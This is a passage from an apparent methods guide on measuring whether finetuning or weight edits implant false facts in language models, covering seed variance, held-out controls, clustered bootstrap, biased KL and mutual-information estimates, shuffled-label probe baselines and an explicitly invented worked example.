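The smaller model's scores for true statements hardly changed, but its scores for false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. This rise narrows the gap between true and false statements, as a fall in the scores for true statements does, but it looks like more belief rather than more doubt.

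### Changes of style and luck

A style-only intervention for the cake example could train the model on its own original answers, rewritten in the style of the synthetic documents. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) show that a change in style can look like a loss of knowledge. They finetuned models from three companies to reason in Greek, and a loss of 3.0 points in commonsense accuracy appeared in all 12 finetuned versions. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Repeating the test across 12 versions had not exposed the mistake because the style had changed in all of them.

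Repeated seeds deal with a different problem. The *seed* sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the documents. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had been interpreting. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, they give the number of seeds per method as

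n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds per method, and one of 3.2 points needs about 40. Three runs give only a rough idea of σ, however. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Weight edits can be steadier, but the same check is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues compared FisherEdit and AlphaEdit with three seeds each, reshuffling the edits every time, and every score had a standard deviation below 1 point. FisherEdit's average lead of 2.51 points on paraphrases is well outside that spread, but its 0.16-point lead on neighbouring facts is not.

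### Held-out items, unrelated facts and lucky guesses

Holding items back works best when the researcher also knows what a model could score on them by luck. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with such a control, using the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. A model trains on 57 of them with answers that follow a false rule, such as "add 18 to the right answer", and is tested on the other 24. A control model trains on answers that are each wrong by a random amount between 1 and 18. Nobody could infer its held-out answers from the training data, so its score measures what chance and memory produce. The toolkit also drops any sum for which the model's earlier answer fit the rule. With 24 items, the uncertainty is large. A score of 12 has an exact 95% confidence interval from 29%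 to 71%.

Plain accuracy on unrelated facts can hide damage. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 control questions correctly, and after an edit it gets 10 of those wrong but 10 others right. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the model has kept only 87.5% of its original correct answers. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for changes to weights, therefore counts only the questions that the original model got right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses that the model wouldn't repeat on a second test even without an edit, so the placebo model should go through the same calculation.

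*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) combines several of these controls in a study of grammar. English speakers say "donated the books to the library", not "donated the library the books". The researchers finetuned a small GPT-2 model on text that tripled the frequency of the usual form for ten verbs. For those verbs, the surprisal of the unusual form relative to the usual one rose by 0.73 bits per word, and by at least 0.66 bits with each of five seeds. It rose by 0.03 bits for ten control verbs that appeared equally in both forms, and by 0.02 bits for verbs that the training didn't target. Tripling the *unusual* form instead lowered the difference by 0.29 bits, so the direction of the effect depended on the content of the text.

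The last control in the table matters most when a claim is plausible. In the false-facts experiments, the probe already gave the invented planet a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model before training. Training raised this by 0.05, so a researcher who looked only at the final score would have credited the documents with a belief that was mostly there already. Slocum and colleagues had a similar problem with recent events. They chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a model that had read about neither version would assign a high probability to the false one, in which nothing happened.

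### Resample facts, not prompts

Any set of test facts is a sample, and another set would give a somewhat different score. The *bootstrap* estimates how much the score would vary. A computer draws facts at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, and recalculates the score. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval.

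The computer should draw whole facts and keep all the prompts for each one together. Ten prompts about one fact tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than ten prompts about ten facts. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts about the same fact and m is the number of prompts per fact, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

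1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 40 facts, 10 prompts each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 400 prompts are equivalent to only about 73 independent ones. An accuracy of 60% then has a margin of about 11 points either way instead of 5. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage. The difference can also be small, as in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), where resampling groups widened the intervals by only 11% to 27%.

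Prompts can share sentence templates as well as facts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) resamples templates first and then the items within them, but its three or four templates are too few for a reliable interval. Using more templates would solve this better than any formula.

Two changes narrow the intervals with no drawback. The first is to subtract each fact's score before the intervention from its score after, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. (Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, but its numbers work out to a half.) The second is to use the probability of the right answer instead of a sampled answer, which removes the randomness from sampling answers.

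### Estimates that are too high on average

KL divergence estimated from counts of sampled answers is usually above zero even when two models are identical, because their samples differ by chance. When one distribution is known exactly and the other comes from n samples over K possible answers, the average error is roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats, a standard approximation that *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) discusses. If both come from n samples, the error is about twice as large. With 10 answers and 100 samples from each model, two identical models would appear to differ by about 0.13 bits, half as much as in the example where a quarter of the probability moved from A to B.

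As with incomplete token lists, the KL estimate is infinite if an answer appears in the first sample but not the second. This is why *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) reports that the simple counting method has infinite bias. Adding a small amount to every count keeps the estimate finite but doesn't remove all of the bias.

These errors come from counting. Estimates that use the models' own probabilities, as Amini and colleagues recommend, are right on average. But two runs of the same placebo with different seeds will still have a KL divergence above zero, because their outputs really differ. That value is the baseline for an intervention's KL divergence.

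Mutual information has the same upward bias. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain that chance differences between small groups make the labels look easier to tell apart than they are. For S labels, R possible readings and N examples, their formula for the average error becomes

bias ≈ (S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

if every reading can occur with every label. Suppose a researcher sorts a probe's score into 16 bins and has 200 true or false statements. A probe that knows nothing would appear to carry about 0.05 bits.

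Shuffling the labels shows what estimates chance alone produces. The researcher randomly reassigns the same labels among the statements and repeats the whole calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. The real estimate has to stand out from the shuffled ones. Ince and colleagues say the uncorrected estimate is better for this purpose, because correcting the bias adds noise. If each fact has several prompts, they should all receive the same shuffled label. Otherwise the baseline will be too low, for the same reason that a bootstrap over prompts gives too narrow an interval.

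A trained probe that is tested on new examples gives a lower bound, so it should tend to underestimate the information present. It still needs the shuffled baseline, because other steps can inflate the result. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers, tests each on 100 statements and reports the best score. If the layers held no relevant information and their scores were independent, the best would still be about 60%. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would reveal this inflation, and would also reveal a leak between training and test examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a label with three values scored between 0.69 and 0.91 across 13 models. With shuffled labels they averaged 0.332, almost exactly the one in three expected from guessing.

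A shuffled baseline can't show what the probe detects. If every false statement contains "450", the probe can succeed by finding that number. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trains a classifier on short strings of characters from the text, without any hidden states. If the probe does no better than this classifier, its accuracy is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the wording.

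### A constructed case

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 40 false facts and tries three interventions: training that changes only the model's style, a weight edit that fails when the prompt is reworded, and document training that successfully implants the facts. One placebo serves as the baseline for all three, though a real study would need a matching placebo for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, every fact has the same probabilities on its original prompt, and each answer has a short and a long wording, such as "450°F" and "450 degrees Fahrenheit".

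| Response | Before | Placebo | Style change | Failed edit | Fact taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer, short | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Old answer, long | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| New answer, short | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| New answer, long | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The next table gives the measures. Accuracy counts the new answer as correct, surprisal sums over both wordings, and KL divergence is KL(before‖after). A separate probe was trained for each model to distinguish true from false statements about settled facts. It then classified two statements for each changed fact, one with the old answer and one with the new. The transfer score is the share of 10 dependent tasks per fact in which the response fits the new fact.

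| Measure | Placebo | Style change | Failed edit | Fact taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original prompt (%) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy, held-out paraphrases (%) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| Surprisal of new answer (bits) | 4.06 | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| KL over wordings (bits) | 0.11 | 1.74 | 4.16 | 2.13 |
| KL over answers (bits) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.01 | 2.13 |
| Probe verdicts that fit the new fact (%) | 5 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
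| Probe bound (bits) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Transfer score (%) | 6 | 5 | 8 | 66 |

Accuracy on the original prompt rules out the style change but can't distinguish between the other two possibilities. The paraphrase results distinguish them, because the edit worked for one wording and rarely for others.

Surprisal on the original prompt wrongly ranks the failed edit above the successful training, because the edit made the new answer more likely. KL divergence over answers gives the same wrong ranking, since it is almost twice as large for the failed edit. KL divergence over wordings is nearly as large for the style change (1.74 bits) as for the real change of fact (2.13 bits), but grouping the wordings reduces the style change's divergence to zero.

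The probe bound is 1 − h(e), where e is the probe's error rate when the new facts count as true. It is the same for e = 0.15 and e = 0.85, because a probe that is wrong 85% of the time is as informative as one that is wrong 15% of the time. The bound is therefore identical for the failed edit, which left the old facts looking true, and for the training that replaced them. It is highest for the placebo, where the probe still clearly classifies the old facts as true. The percentage in the row above is needed to tell which set of facts the probe classifies as true.

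The 66% transfer score has to be compared with the placebo's 6% and with the model's score when it applies facts from its original training. If the model scores 75% on those facts, 66% is close to how well it uses ordinary knowledge.

Two measures can agree and still both be wrong:

- *Surprisal of one wording and KL over wordings.* After the style change, the long wording of the new answer is four times as likely, so its surprisal falls by 2 bits. With a KL divergence of 1.74 bits, this looks like a fact on its way in.
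- *Accuracy and surprisal on the original prompt.* Both call the failed edit a success.
- *Surprisal and KL over answers.* Both rank the failed edit above the training that worked.
- *KL over answers and the probe bound.* The failed edit has the larger shift and an equal bound, so it again looks at least as good.

Accuracy on held-out paraphrases and the transfer score together classify all three interventions correctly. The style change altered only the wording, the edit altered an output preference, and the document training made the model use the new facts across wordings and tasks. The last verdict holds only if the model has not become more likely to accept false claims in general, and belief-depth tests would be needed to show whether it keeps the facts when challenged. A retraining test would be needed to show whether the old facts are still in the weights.

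Sampling error matters more for small gains than for large ones. If the difference between the document training's transfer score and the placebo's has a standard deviation of 25 points across the 40 facts, the gain is 60 points, give or take 8. For the failed edit, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gain is 2 points, give or take 3, which is no evidence of transfer. These margins cover only the choice of facts. A difference between seeds as large as the 7.7 points in the Greek experiment would leave most of the 60-point gain in place, but it could create or erase the 2-point gain.
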